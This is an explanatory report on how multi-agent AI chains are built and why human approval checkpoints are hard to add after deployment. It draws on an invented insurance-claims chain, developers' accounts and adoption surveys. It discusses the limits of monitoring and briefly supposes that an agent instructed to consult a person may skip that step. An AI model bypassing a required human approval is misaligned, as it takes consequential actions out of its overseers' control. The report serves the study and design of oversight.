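# Multi-agent AI systems in deployment, and the difficulty of adding human oversight after they are built

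## Chains of AI agents and human checkpoints: the terms and an example

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as a database search or a payment system. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents pass work to one another, each with its own instructions and context (the text that the model receives before it produces its next output). One agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and the last agent may send an email, change a record or pay out money without anyone having read the earlier outputs.

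A human checkpoint is a point where such a system stops until a person approves, edits or rejects its next step. An organisation can include checkpoints from the start or try to add them once the system is running. Retrofitting a control means adding it to a system that is already in use.

### An invented example: five agents and 2,000 claims a day

The insurer in this example is an invention, and so are its figures. It handles 2,000 claims a day, and each claim goes through five agents:

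- Agent A reads the claim form and the attached documents and extracts the facts.
- Agent B checks whether the customer's policy covers the event.
- Agent C estimates the amount.
- Agent D drafts the decision.
- Agent E pays the customer and sends the notification.

Suppose a customer's pipe bursts on 3 March, two days before her policy begins. She fills in the form by hand, and A reads the 3 as an 8. B compares 8 March with the policy and finds that the damage is covered. C produces a reasonable estimate, D drafts a clear letter of approval, and E pays. The insurer has paid a claim it did not owe, even though four of the five agents worked correctly on the input they received.

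The insurer built this chain without a human checkpoint. It now wants one.

### The parts of a chain

A to E are agents because each works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Agent B might search the policy, find a reference to a later amendment and look that up before answering. Nobody has fixed the number of steps in advance. A layer of software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until someone approves it.

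The chain is the path that a piece of work takes through the system, including any parallel branches. The insurer's chain is a straight line, though B and C could work on the same claim at the same time. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the work, assigns it and collects the results. A subagent is an agent that receives its task from an orchestrator or another agent. The insurer's orchestrator could be a short conventional program that starts B when A has finished. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a central model breaks a task into parts that nobody could have listed beforehand and delegates them.

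Some systems have no orchestrator. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds: a "swarm", in which agents work out a shared problem in conversation, and a "task force", in which agents have permanent, separate jobs, such as finance and personnel, and contact each other when they need to. In such systems, the agents determine the path of a piece of work only as they exchange messages.

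A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework uses an insurance example, in which a claims agent can pass on either a paragraph of prose or named fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. With named fields, software can check that every field has an entry of the right type, and engineers have a fixed place to attach logging. Such a check would catch a missing date on the burst-pipe claim, but it would not flag 8 March as an error, because 8 March is a valid date.

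A side effect is a change that an agent makes outside the chain. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives emails, files, transactions, database changes and posted content as examples. In the insurer's chain only E has side effects, because A to D write only for the next agent. The handoff from D to E is therefore the last point at which a person could stop a claim before the insurer pays it. If B could write to customers to ask for missing papers, the chain would have side effects much earlier.

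Saved state is the record from which a paused chain can resume. A trace is the linked record of everything that happened to one piece of work across all agents. An investigator would use it to find where 3 March became 8 March. Some software calls saved state a "checkpoint", and Reid and colleagues use that word both for a human approval and for a point to which engineers can roll back a failed task. Saving state has little to do with human approval, since a chain can save its state every few seconds and never consult a person.

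### Many steps, many models, many agents

People often confuse multi-agent systems with multi-step workflows. In a workflow, as Anthropic uses the word, developers write the path in advance and the models follow it, whereas an agent directs its own process and use of tools. A program that calls a model to write marketing copy and then calls a model to translate it is a workflow and contains no agent. In Gradient Institute's 2025 report, Reid and colleagues make the same distinction but add that errors can cascade through workflows too. Oversight therefore still matters in systems without agents.

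The other is the system with several models. The number of models in a system does not indicate how many agents it has. A company may send easy customer questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a more capable model, but each question goes to only one of them, and no agent passes work to another. Several agents can also share one model, as all five of the insurer's agents could. A developer can even run the same agent specification several times at once, and each running copy has its own context and counts as a separate agent.

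The insurer's chain combines a workflow with agents. Its developers fixed the order from A to E in code, as in a workflow, but the model chooses its own steps within each stage. If they replaced A with a single model call that fills in a form, A would no longer be an agent, but a diagram of the system would still show the same five boxes, so outsiders who see only the diagram cannot tell whether A is an agent.

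Published definitions differ on whether "agentic AI" means more than one agent. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). In its summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, it uses "AI agents" only for individual systems and says that "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Supervisor applies "agentic AI" to systems that act autonomously towards goals, without requiring more than one agent.

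"Multi-agent" also has more than one definition. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as several agents "working together". Reid and colleagues require only that one agent can affect what another does or knows, even through a shared file. Two office assistants that edit the same calendar for different employees would qualify under this wider definition, but not under the narrower one used for the insurer, where agents must pass work to one another. Counts of multi-agent systems can therefore differ widely depending on the definition used.

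### Forms of human oversight

The term "human in the loop" is even looser. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, the human may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, intervene, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident. In *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, the software company Atlassian sorts these roles under three common labels. A person is "in" the loop if the agent waits for their approval, "on" the loop if they watch and can step in, and "out of" the loop if they only check logs later.

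A more practical test is what the chain does when the person does nothing.

| Form of oversight | If nobody responds | In the claims chain | Effect on a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action (a human checkpoint) | The chain waits | A claims handler decides on each claim before E pays | Can prevent it, if the handler notices the error |
| Monitoring with power to stop | The chain goes on | A supervisor watches claims on a screen and can halt E | Can prevent it only if the supervisor is faster than E |
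| Escalation by the agent | The referred claim waits; the rest go on | B refers a claim because the policy wording is unclear | Can prevent it only if an agent refers that claim |
| Review afterwards | The chain goes on | An auditor reads a sample of last week's claims | Can find it, and perhaps recover the money |

Approval before an action has the strictest requirements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent must stop before any action with serious consequences, give a person the relevant facts in an orderly form, and wait until that person's explicit decision is recorded. A message that appears on a handler's screen while the payment is under way does not meet these requirements. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification, not control, when an agent takes an irreversible action before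 asking.

A checkpoint also differs from an automatic limit. Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission, which means blocking disallowed actions, from authority, which means having the right person exercise informed judgment before a consequential action goes ahead. A rule that rejects every payment above a certain sum falls under permission. It may be an excellent rule, but it rejects payments without anyone looking at the claim.

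Monitoring means watching a chain while it runs or afterwards, without stopping it by default. Live monitoring appeals to organisations that do not want to slow the work down. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe meaningful oversight as the ability to watch agents in real time and override them where necessary, but they doubt how well this works when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. If the insurer's chain runs around the clock, a claim reaches E every 43 seconds on average. A supervisor who spots a problem with the burst-pipe claim will probably do so after the payment. Stopping E then still protects the next customer's claim. Reid and colleagues class the authority to stop or roll back agents as a recovery control, which limits the damage from a failure already under way, rather than a prevention control. Rollback is also limited because some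 actions cannot be undone.

Escalation seems efficient because people see only the difficult cases, but it depends on something triggering a review. The trigger may be in a single agent. Anthropic describes agents that pause for human feedback when they meet an obstacle. It may also be in the orchestrator, which, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs across the whole system.

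An illustration by Reid and colleagues shows how easily an agent can go ahead without consulting a person. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in prose, without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. When the same request arrives as a form, the empty airport field stops the booking until the contractor supplies the airport. Escalation therefore works well for gaps that software can detect. With the misread date, however, every field has an entry, so B has no reason to refer the claim to a person.

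Reviewing a payment after it has been made cannot prevent it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that review afterwards is not enough by itself for irreversible actions, such as financial transactions and emails to third parties, where the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not ask for approval of every action. Review afterwards also has a benefit that the other kinds of oversight lack, because an auditor with time to compare the original forms with A's output could discover that A regularly confuses 3 and 8. The insurer could then correct A before the next thousand claims.

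*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that someone has to assess agents' conduct while the system runs, because AI systems make errors that checking their outputs does not reliably reveal, and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. This argument counts against weak checkpoints as well as late reviews. If the insurer's handler saw only D's draft letter, she would approve it, because the letter is clear, the amount is plausible and the policy was in force on 8 March. She could prevent the payment, but she would not have seen the handwritten form at the other end of the chain, which contains the information she needed.

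People can also act before any agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies forms of oversight work among software developers, including setting limits for an agent and drafting a plan with it. Both can prevent certain mistakes, but neither puts a person between D and E.

### The three questions

The insurer wants each claim held after D until someone has approved it. How large a change this is depends first on how developers build such chains, and in particular on whether the software between two agents can stop and wait. Developers' own descriptions can answer that for individual systems, but they cannot show whether those systems are typical. Finding out how common such chains are requires counts and surveys, and attention to what each of them counted as an agent.

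A late checkpoint is hard to add, partly because the software has to keep a half-finished claim intact while it waits, and partly because a person has to find the mistake in a claim that five agents have already made presentable.

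## Developers' own descriptions: how deployed chains are built

The insurer's own code starts agent E, so its engineers know exactly where a payment could wait for approval. In many chains, however, a model decides which agent runs next or several agents work at once, so it is less clear what a checkpoint would stop. Companies that build such systems have described them at length, mostly on their own engineering blogs.

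### Five arrangements

Developers have no agreed list of ways to arrange agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes five, including agents that communicate through a message bus and agents that build on one another's findings in a shared store. According to *AI Agent Orchestration*, a guide from the data-platform company Snowflake, Microsoft distinguishes sequential, concurrent, handoff and group-chat arrangements. The table below covers most of the arrangements in both lists. Its last column, on where a person could step in, is inferred from each layout because developers say little about this.

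| Arrangement | What crosses the handoff | Who decides the next step | Where a person could most easily stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | A document or a structured record | Code that developers wrote in advance | At any handoff, and at the latest before the first side effect |
| Orchestrator with parallel subagents | A task description on the way out, a summary or file on the way back | The orchestrator, usually a model | After the plan, or when all subagents have returned |
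| Router to specialists | The request, often with the whole conversation so far | The router once, then the specialist | Before the specialist uses a tool that has side effects |
| Writer and checker | A draft one way, comments the other | The checker's verdict, or a limit on the number of rounds | After the checker accepts the draft |
| Direct exchange between peers | Messages, or entries in a shared store | Each agent for itself | Only at the tools, since work has no single route between agents |

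Snowflake argues that designs are best distinguished by where control lies and which decisions developers leave to a model. This distinction also matters for checkpoints. In a fixed sequence, developers can write a pause into the code between two agents, and no model can skip it. If a model chooses the next step, developers can instruct it to ask a person first, but it may not follow the instruction, so a dependable stop has to be built into the harness or the tools.

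A router reads each request and passes it to one specialist agent. The insurer could use a router to send claims to one agent and complaints to another. A person could approve the router's choice, but no agent has done any work at that point, so the person can judge little except whether the request is going to the right agent.

Anthropic calls "generator-verifier", in which one agent writes and another checks, the simplest multi-agent pattern and one of the most deployed. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a conference tutorial whose presenters include staff of Bloomberg and Salesforce, describes a related design as common in finance. One component plans an analysis, another carries it out and a third verifies it. The verifier is software, so its acceptance is not human approval, but it marks a point when the draft is complete and nothing has yet left the chain.

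Agents that work as peers are harder to interrupt. *Claude Code Swarms*, an article on Anthropic's coding tool, describes teams in which a lead agent delegates to several teammates and the agents write to one another's inboxes. A person who had to review every message before it was delivered would be overwhelmed by half-finished discussion.

Some developers have adopted direct messages between agents because they were tired of relaying information themselves. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) says he used to run several coding agents at once and carry information between them by hand. He would read a bug report in his customer-support thread and paste it into a new coding thread. When OpenAI's Codex app let threads start and message other threads, he gave each project an orchestrator that creates and coordinates the others. At first, a green mark in a thread's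 title meant that a change was ready for his decision. He later dropped the marks, but he still calls himself the bottleneck. Macomber (2026), in *Orchestrate Your Coding Agents with Bitrig*, also advertises that agents can get context from each other instead of asking the user for it.

Because Groth copied and pasted the work himself, it waited until he had at least seen it. Nobody had designed this step as a checkpoint, and copying is not careful review, but an organisation that automates such handoffs can lose a point of human control that was never in its diagrams.

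### Anthropic's research system

The Research feature that Anthropic described in June 2025 is an orchestrator with parallel subagents. In one of the company's tests, it had to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator, called the lead agent, analyses such a question, makes a plan and saves it to external memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, which search separately and return their findings. The lead agent reads the findings and either starts more subagents or ends the search. A citation agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources before the user receives it.

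The lead agent's task descriptions turned out to need a lot of detail. When it asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers now have the lead agent specify each task's objective, output format, suitable tools and sources, and limits. They also wrote rules into the prompts for how many agents to use: one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

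Subagents are designed to condense their findings before returning them to the lead agent, which could not hold everything they read. However, neither the lead agent nor a person who reads only the summary can see what a subagent left out. For some results, such as code and reports, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work as files and pass on only a reference, so that information is not lost in retelling. This would also help human reviewers, who could open the original.

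Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. Multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as chats, while agents in general use about 4 times as many. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly by using enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Some of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic does not say how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, or how many questions the evaluation contained.

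In Anthropic's account, no person approves any step between the question and the report. This matters less than it would in the claims chain, because the system mainly reads. The design still has a convenient place for a checkpoint, because the lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish before it continues. At that point, no subagent is working and all the findings are in one place. Anthropic regards this wait as a bottleneck, because one slow subagent can delay the whole system and the lead agent cannot steer the others in the meantime. The company expected to move to asynchronous execution, in which agents work concurrently and start new subagents as needed. That would be faster but would remove the pause where a checkpoint could go.

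Anthropic has since built such designs, at least for testing. Its *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* gives sample code for the two arrangements behind the multi-agent results published for Claude Opus 4.8: a fixed team of agents, and subagents that run asynchronously. Every agent has an inbox. The sample contains only the messaging and no real task, so it does not show that the Research feature now works this way.

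The 2025 account also gives some indication of what adding oversight later would involve. The system saves its progress so it can resume after an error, because restarting is expensive and frustrates users. Saved state therefore already exists, although Anthropic built it for recovering from errors rather than for waiting on human approval. Running agents may be at any stage when engineers release an update, so the company keeps the old and new versions running side by side and moves traffic over gradually. If the update added a human checkpoint, research begun on the old version would presumably finish without it. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent can alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so an added instruction to consult a person could have effects elsewhere in the chain that engineers would have to test for.

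### Microsoft's enterprise assistant

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) combines several customers' deployments into one generalised example and omits the details of individual organisations.

The example is an assistant that answers business users' questions. An orchestrator agent checks whether a request is within the assistant's scope and delegates it to specialist agents, so the design combines an orchestrator with a router. The specialists query company data through tools and run code in an isolated environment. They can also use confidential knowledge to inform an answer but must not reveal it there, so a reviewer without access to that knowledge could not fully check the answer.

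When a job outlasts a single response, users expect to see progress and expect cancellation to stop "the work itself". A cancel button could instead close the conversation on the screen while the job keeps running. Even a button that does stop the job only helps if the user is there to press it.

These agents run on Foundry, a platform Microsoft sells. Foundry supplies each agent's computing environment, identity and traces, while the customer is responsible for orchestration, permissions and the effects on the business. Adding an approval step before a consequential action would therefore largely be the customer's job. When Microsoft published the account, several relevant features were previews, which it does not recommend for production, including the store for saved state, resilient execution of long jobs, and the points at which a control can intervene in a tool call. Customers could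 build their own versions of these features, and previews often become finished products within months, but a company that wanted to add a checkpoint in October 2026 could not assume that the platform had one ready.

In the second part of the series, Microsoft says that a person should approve every release. That person approves a version of the software, not what an agent does with a particular request, so the agents could then handle thousands of requests without consulting anyone. The series also treats each geographic region as a separate release, with its own configuration and tests. A company that operates in six regions would have to add a checkpoint six times if it did so after deployment, and until it had finished, the same request could wait for a person in one region and proceed without one in another.

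### One agent or several

The day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan, a co-founder of the coding-agent company Cognition, advised developers against multi-agent systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan imagines an agent that has to copy the video game Flappy Bird. The agent asks one subagent for a background with green pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second produces a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

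Sending both subagents the original request would help, but each would still make choices the other could not see, such as the visual style. Yan draws two principles from this. Agents should share full traces, not only individual messages, and developers should remember that every action contains unstated decisions, which may conflict with another agent's. He concludes that developers should normally use a single agent that works through the task in order. For very long tasks, he suggests adding a model that compresses the history into its key details and decisions. He admits that this is hard to get right, and it brings back some of the information loss he wanted to avoid.

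Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, a quick reply from another vendor, compares dismissing multi-agent systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The programmer Simon Willison had also been a sceptic, but wrote that Anthropic's description had persuaded him (Willison, 2025). LangChain, which makes software for building agents, pointed out that Cognition and Anthropic were both largely concerned with how to give each agent the context it needs.

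LangChain's reading seems the most accurate. Anthropic had said that most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. Two search agents may duplicate work, but two coding agents, which Yan was writing about, can produce incompatible pieces of a program. Yan kept to his view as the guest in a session that its host summarised in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which compares such systems to a game of telephone.

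*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) revises part of the position Yan took in his first post ten months earlier. It reports that Cognition now runs multi-agent systems in its coding product, Devin, and that they work best when one agent does the writing and the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". In Yan's main example, Devin proposes a change to a program and a second agent, Devin Review, looks for bugs in it. The reviewer starts with only the proposed change and none of the writer's history. Yan had expected shared context to help, as his own principle implied, but the reviewer did better without it. He suggests that the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the code for itself and so questions things that the writer took for granted. A shorter context also leaves the model with less to keep track of.

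According to Yan, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. He does not say how many bugs it misses or who judged the severity. The agents may go through several rounds of review and fixes, and Devin decides which findings to act on based on what it knows of the user's instructions. By the time a person opens the proposed change, the agents have usually fixed most of the bugs. That person has less to correct, but sees a tidier version than Devin first wrote, and Devin has already decided whether to reject any of the findings.

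Coding chains have the advantage of an existing review step. Programmers had long submitted changes as pull requests, which a colleague reads before anyone merges them into the main program. Cognition's agents, like Groth's, also submit their work as pull requests. The insurer's chain has no such step between D and E, because its developers connected the draft decision directly to the payment.

Cognition also tried letting a cheap model query a more capable one when a task became difficult. The cheap model passes on its full history, since a selection might omit something the other model needs. This worked better between two leading models than with Cognition's own model, SWE-1.5. The results with SWE-1.5 were disappointing because it was poor at selecting when to query the other model and what to query it about, a weakness that also applies to escalation to people.

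For larger jobs, a manager Devin divides the work among child Devins and coordinates them. Yan says that Cognition had to correct several problems through training or prompting. Managers gave overly detailed instructions without enough context on the code, and agents assumed that their children had information they had never been given. He still regards free-form swarms, in which agents negotiate with each other in arbitrary networks, as mostly a distraction. His single-writer rule is harder to apply at this scale, though, because more than one child presumably writes code for a feature that spans ten pull requests.

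Anthropic's advice has become more cautious for ordinary use. *Building multi-agent systems* says that developers often use several agents where one would perform better, and that some teams spent months on elaborate designs before learning what better prompting of a single agent could do. In October 2026, Anthropic advised that using fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay, if the main agent receives context and tools as it needs them. In November, Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. This result is compatible with the advice because software can check a formal proof, so the agents' exchanges matter less than whether the proof passes. Yan says that earlier demonstrations, in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler, also had a simple test of success, which most real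 software lacks.

The choice between these designs affects human oversight, though neither company made it for that reason. If only one agent can make changes, a person has one place to guard, but if ten can, engineers must find every tool that has a side effect and put a control in front of each. Merging agents also has a drawback, because if the insurer replaced A to E with one agent, it would lose the handoff between D and E and would have to attach a checkpoint to the payment tool instead.

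### Agents with different owners

Each system described so far belongs to one organisation or runs under its control. If the insurer replaced C with a repair firm's agent, the chain would span two organisations. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 for exchanges of this kind. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes such protocols as machine-readable contracts for finding other agents, delegating work to them and managing permissions. Without them, agents have to co-ordinate through free-form text, which the review calls brittle. Microsoft compares common agent protocols to the standards the internet runs on.

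Under Agent2Agent, the repair firm publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. The insurer's agent sends a request. If the work takes time, the firm's agent returns a task with an identifier and a status, such as working, completed, failed or needing more input. The firm's agent sends the estimate as a document or structured data.

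The insurer sees the status and the estimate, but not the repair firm's prompts, tools, memory or intermediate steps. The protocol does not require the firm to reveal whether one agent, five agents or a person produced the figure. It is designed this way because companies want to exchange work without disclosing how their agents function. The insurer's trace therefore stops at the boundary between the two companies. The insurer can put checkpoints before the request goes out and after the estimate comes back, but not in between. The status for further input gives the firm's agent a standard way to stop and ask a question, and the firm decides when its agent uses it.

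### The limits of builders' accounts

Most of these descriptions come from companies that sell the models, platforms or agents. They are good evidence of how the designers meant work to flow, and often the only public evidence, but they mostly describe successes. Companies tend to report failures after fixing them, as with Anthropic's 50 subagents. Yan's admission about SWE-1.5 is unusual because Cognition had not yet solved the problem when he wrote.

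A deployed system may require human approval even if the developer's description doesn't mention it. Microsoft, for example, may have left out its customers' approval steps when it generalised their systems. Where a published design does include an approval step, busy staff may approve requests without reviewing them. Only the people who operate a chain can say what normally happens in it. The descriptions also don't show how common each arrangement is. Anthropic gives no figure to support "among the most deployed", and Yang and colleagues give none for their claim about finance.

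## Market estimates, platform data and surveys: how many deployments are multi-agent

Estimates of how many organisations run multi-agent systems range from very few to almost three-quarters. *Design your agent OS to win the AI future* (Cushman, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2026), a report by the analyst firm HFS Research in partnership with the IT services company Cognizant, puts the share at 73% of companies adopting agentic AI. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that only a small minority of enterprises have agentic AI in meaningful production, and that multi-agent systems that work at scale are "rarer still".

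Other figures lie in between or measure something else. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that use of multi-agent systems on the company's data platform grew by 327% in four months. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* implies that half of all agents belong to multi-agent systems. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Adoption 2026* (2026) includes the widely repeated figure that 22% of production deployments coordinate three or more agents.

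| Source | Date | Figure | What the source counted | Out of what | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman and colleagues | 2026 | 73% | Companies that run multi-agent systems | Adopters of agentic AI | HFS sells research; Cognizant sells help with building agents |
| Databricks | January 2026, with data from July to October 2025 | 327% growth | Use of multi-agent systems, probably of one product | No starting level given | Sells the platform |
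| Digital Applied | April 2026 | 22% | Deployments that coordinate three or more agents | Production deployments | Company blog that links to the firm's own guides on agents |
| Anthropic | Survey in late 2025 | 57% | Organisations that use agents for multi-stage workflows | Over 500 technical leaders in the US | Sells the models |
| Salesforce | Survey in October and November 2025 | 50% | Agents that belong to a multi-agent system | Agents at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Sells agents and software to connect them |
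| Forrester | 2026 | "Rarer still" | Multi-agent systems at scale | Enterprises, with no percentage | Sells research and advice |

Most of these publishers have a reason to make multi-agent systems seem common. But the figures could differ this much without any exaggeration, because each is a share of a different total.

### Why the figures can all be true

Suppose 60 out of 100 organisations use agents, and 15 of those have at least one multi-agent system. Together the 60 run 300 agent systems, of which 30 are multi-agent. Multi-agent systems are then present at 15% of all organisations and 25% of those that use agents, but make up only 10% of agent systems.

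With a few more assumptions, the multi-agent share comes out much higher. If each multi-agent system contains nine agents, the 30 multi-agent systems contain 270 agents, as many as the 270 single-agent systems. If each multi-agent system also costs ten times as much as a single-agent one, multi-agent systems account for more than half of spending. An analyst who surveys only the 20 adopters with the most AI experience might find 11 of the 15 organisations among them.

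| Question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many organisations have a multi-agent system? | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| How many adopters have one? | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| How many of the 20 most experienced adopters have one? | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| How many agent systems are multi-agent? | 30 of 300 | 10% |
| How many agents belong to a multi-agent system? | 270 of 540 | 50% |
| How much spending goes on multi-agent systems? | 300 of 570 units | 53% |

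If a multi-agent system costs five times as much as a single-agent one instead of ten, the multi-agent share of spending falls to 36%, even though the number of agents is the same. A regulator who wants to know how many organisations run such chains needs the share of organisations, 15%. The share of systems, 10%, would be more useful to a software company deciding whether its approval tools must handle several agents.

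### Surveys of companies

HFS surveyed leaders at 202 companies that already had agents in production, all from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. It asked how many agents were in production in each company's "most successful and mature deployment". Of the respondents, 46% said one, 22% said two to four, and 33% said five or more (the percentages are rounded), so about 54% had more than one agent. Cushman and colleagues do not show how they arrived at their figure of 73%. The only 73% in their charts is the share of respondents who were satisfied with access to data, which may be a coincidence.

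The report's summary also uses a denominator carelessly. It states that 22% of companies with five or more agents experienced unexpected agent behaviour, but the exhibit behind that figure covers 108 leaders who answered an optional question. Only about 67 companies in the whole survey had five or more agents.

Even 54% is probably too high for adopters in general. The question was only about each company's best deployment, so a company with one ten-agent system and forty single-agent systems would count as a ten-agent company. The sample also left out beginners. Respondents who rated their company's use of AI lowest still said that it was scaling AI, with several production use cases across functions. The agents in one deployment may also work side by side without passing anything to one another, so they would not form a chain like the insurer's.

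Another question in the same survey is more relevant to co-ordination. A third of respondents said their company had implemented agents at scale "with multiple agents working in coordination". 16% described agents as a core part of their strategy, and 51% had deployed a small number in limited production. Some companies in the last two groups presumably have multi-agent systems too, so a third is a cautious estimate of the share of surveyed companies that have them.

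Most companies with five or more agents had ten or fewer, so the report's average of about 12 for this group can also be misleading. Across the whole sample, 21% of companies had five to ten agents, 8% had 11 to 20 and 3% had 21 to 30. A small number of very large deployments pulled up the average. HFS Research (2026) drew a more cautious conclusion from a separate survey of 505 decision-makers. It found that 92% of executives expected agentic AI to reshape how work gets done, but concluded that maturity was not widespread.

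Anthropic's 57% comes from a survey of over 500 technical leaders in the United States, which the company ran with the research firm Material. It measures the complexity of the work, not the number of agents. One agent can carry out a multi-stage workflow by itself, as it would if the insurer merged A to E. A single agent with access to each team's software could also handle processes across several teams or functions, so the 16% of organisations whose agents do this may not be using multi-agent systems either.

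The 57% does suggest an upper limit on the share of organisations with multi-agent systems, because work that passes between agents has at least two stages. But some respondents may not have known that they had such a system. In the same survey, 21% of organisations relied entirely on ready-made agents. Salesforce's respondents reported that 36% of their agents were prebuilt and another 34% came embedded in larger software platforms. A manager who buys such a product may see a single assistant and not know whether one agent or several produce its answers.

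Salesforce surveyed 1,050 IT leaders in nine countries and territories. The average number of agents per organisation was 12 and was projected to grow by 67%, to about 20, within two years. In the headline of its announcement, Salesforce called this a surge in "multi-agent adoption", although all of the additional agents could work alone.

The same survey found, more usefully, that 50% of agents work in isolation instead of as part of a multi-agent system. This means at most a third of systems are multi-agent, because each isolated agent counts as a system of its own and a multi-agent system needs at least two agents. For example, suppose an organisation has the average 12 agents, and six of them work alone. If the other six work in pairs, it has nine systems, of which three, or 33%, are multi-agent. If the six form a single chain, it has seven systems, of which one, or 14%, is multi-agent.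 In general, if half of all agents belong to multi-agent systems with an average of *k* agents each, the multi-agent share of systems is 1/(*k* + 1).

This calculation depends on respondents' estimates, and few IT leaders can have checked how every agent in a large company is connected. Salesforce also defines agents broadly, and its examples include tools that schedule meetings and send follow-ups. The company sells software for connecting agents, so it benefits when customers worry about how many of theirs are isolated.

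Forrester drew on conversations with people who design agentic systems and on its own surveys, in which three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agentic AI. Its judgement that scaled multi-agent systems are rare conflicts less with the HFS count than it seems to. If a company had two agents drafting reports for one department, HFS would record more than one agent in production, but Forrester would hardly call this a multi-agent system at scale.

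Other surveys support the view that adoption is widespread but limited. According to slides from the market-research company IDC (2026), 29% of enterprises had agents in production across several business areas in March 2026, while 47% were still evaluating or piloting them. Databricks cites an MIT Technology Review report in which 19% of organisations had deployed agents, mostly to a limited extent. Yet 83% of organisations in Salesforce's survey said that most or all of their teams had adopted agents. The size of this gap suggests that respondents differ on what counts as an agent, even before they are asked about systems with several agents.

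### Growth on one platform

Databricks has better data than the surveys because it can see what customers run on its platform. Its report uses aggregated data from more than 20,000 organisations, but the growth figure it published doesn't show how common multi-agent systems are.

Growth of 327% means that use reached 4.27 times its starting level. If 100 of 20,000 organisations used multi-agent systems at the start, 427 did four months later, or about 2%. If 1,000 did at the start, 4,270 did at the end, or about 21%. Both cases fit the same growth rate, so the starting level is needed to tell them apart. The multi-agent share of all agent deployments could also have fallen, if the use of single agents grew faster over the same months.

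The report presents the 327% growth alongside Supervisor Agent, a product that co-ordinates other agents and tools. Databricks launched it in July 2025, and its figures for multi-agent use run from July to October. If the 327% refers to Supervisor Agent, as seems likely, the count began in the launch month. Use of a new product often grows quickly from its launch month, especially if the product was available for only part of that month.

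The report does give one share, for October 2025, when Supervisor Agent accounted for 37% of the usage of Agent Bricks, a set of four products for building agents, ahead of a product for extracting information from documents, with 31%. But this figure covers only one set of products on one platform. The unit is also unclear, because the report's methodology defines usage as active customers, while the chart labels it as a number of agents. A supervisor can also co-ordinate tools, so some of these systems may contain only one agent.

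SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) warns that the data do not allow statistical conclusions about enterprises as a whole, and attributes the growth to the rapid introduction of orchestration features. However, it describes the 19% as the share of "audited organizations" with agents at scale, as if the figure came from Databricks' own data. The figure comes from the MIT Technology Review survey and includes organisations that had deployed agents only to a limited extent.

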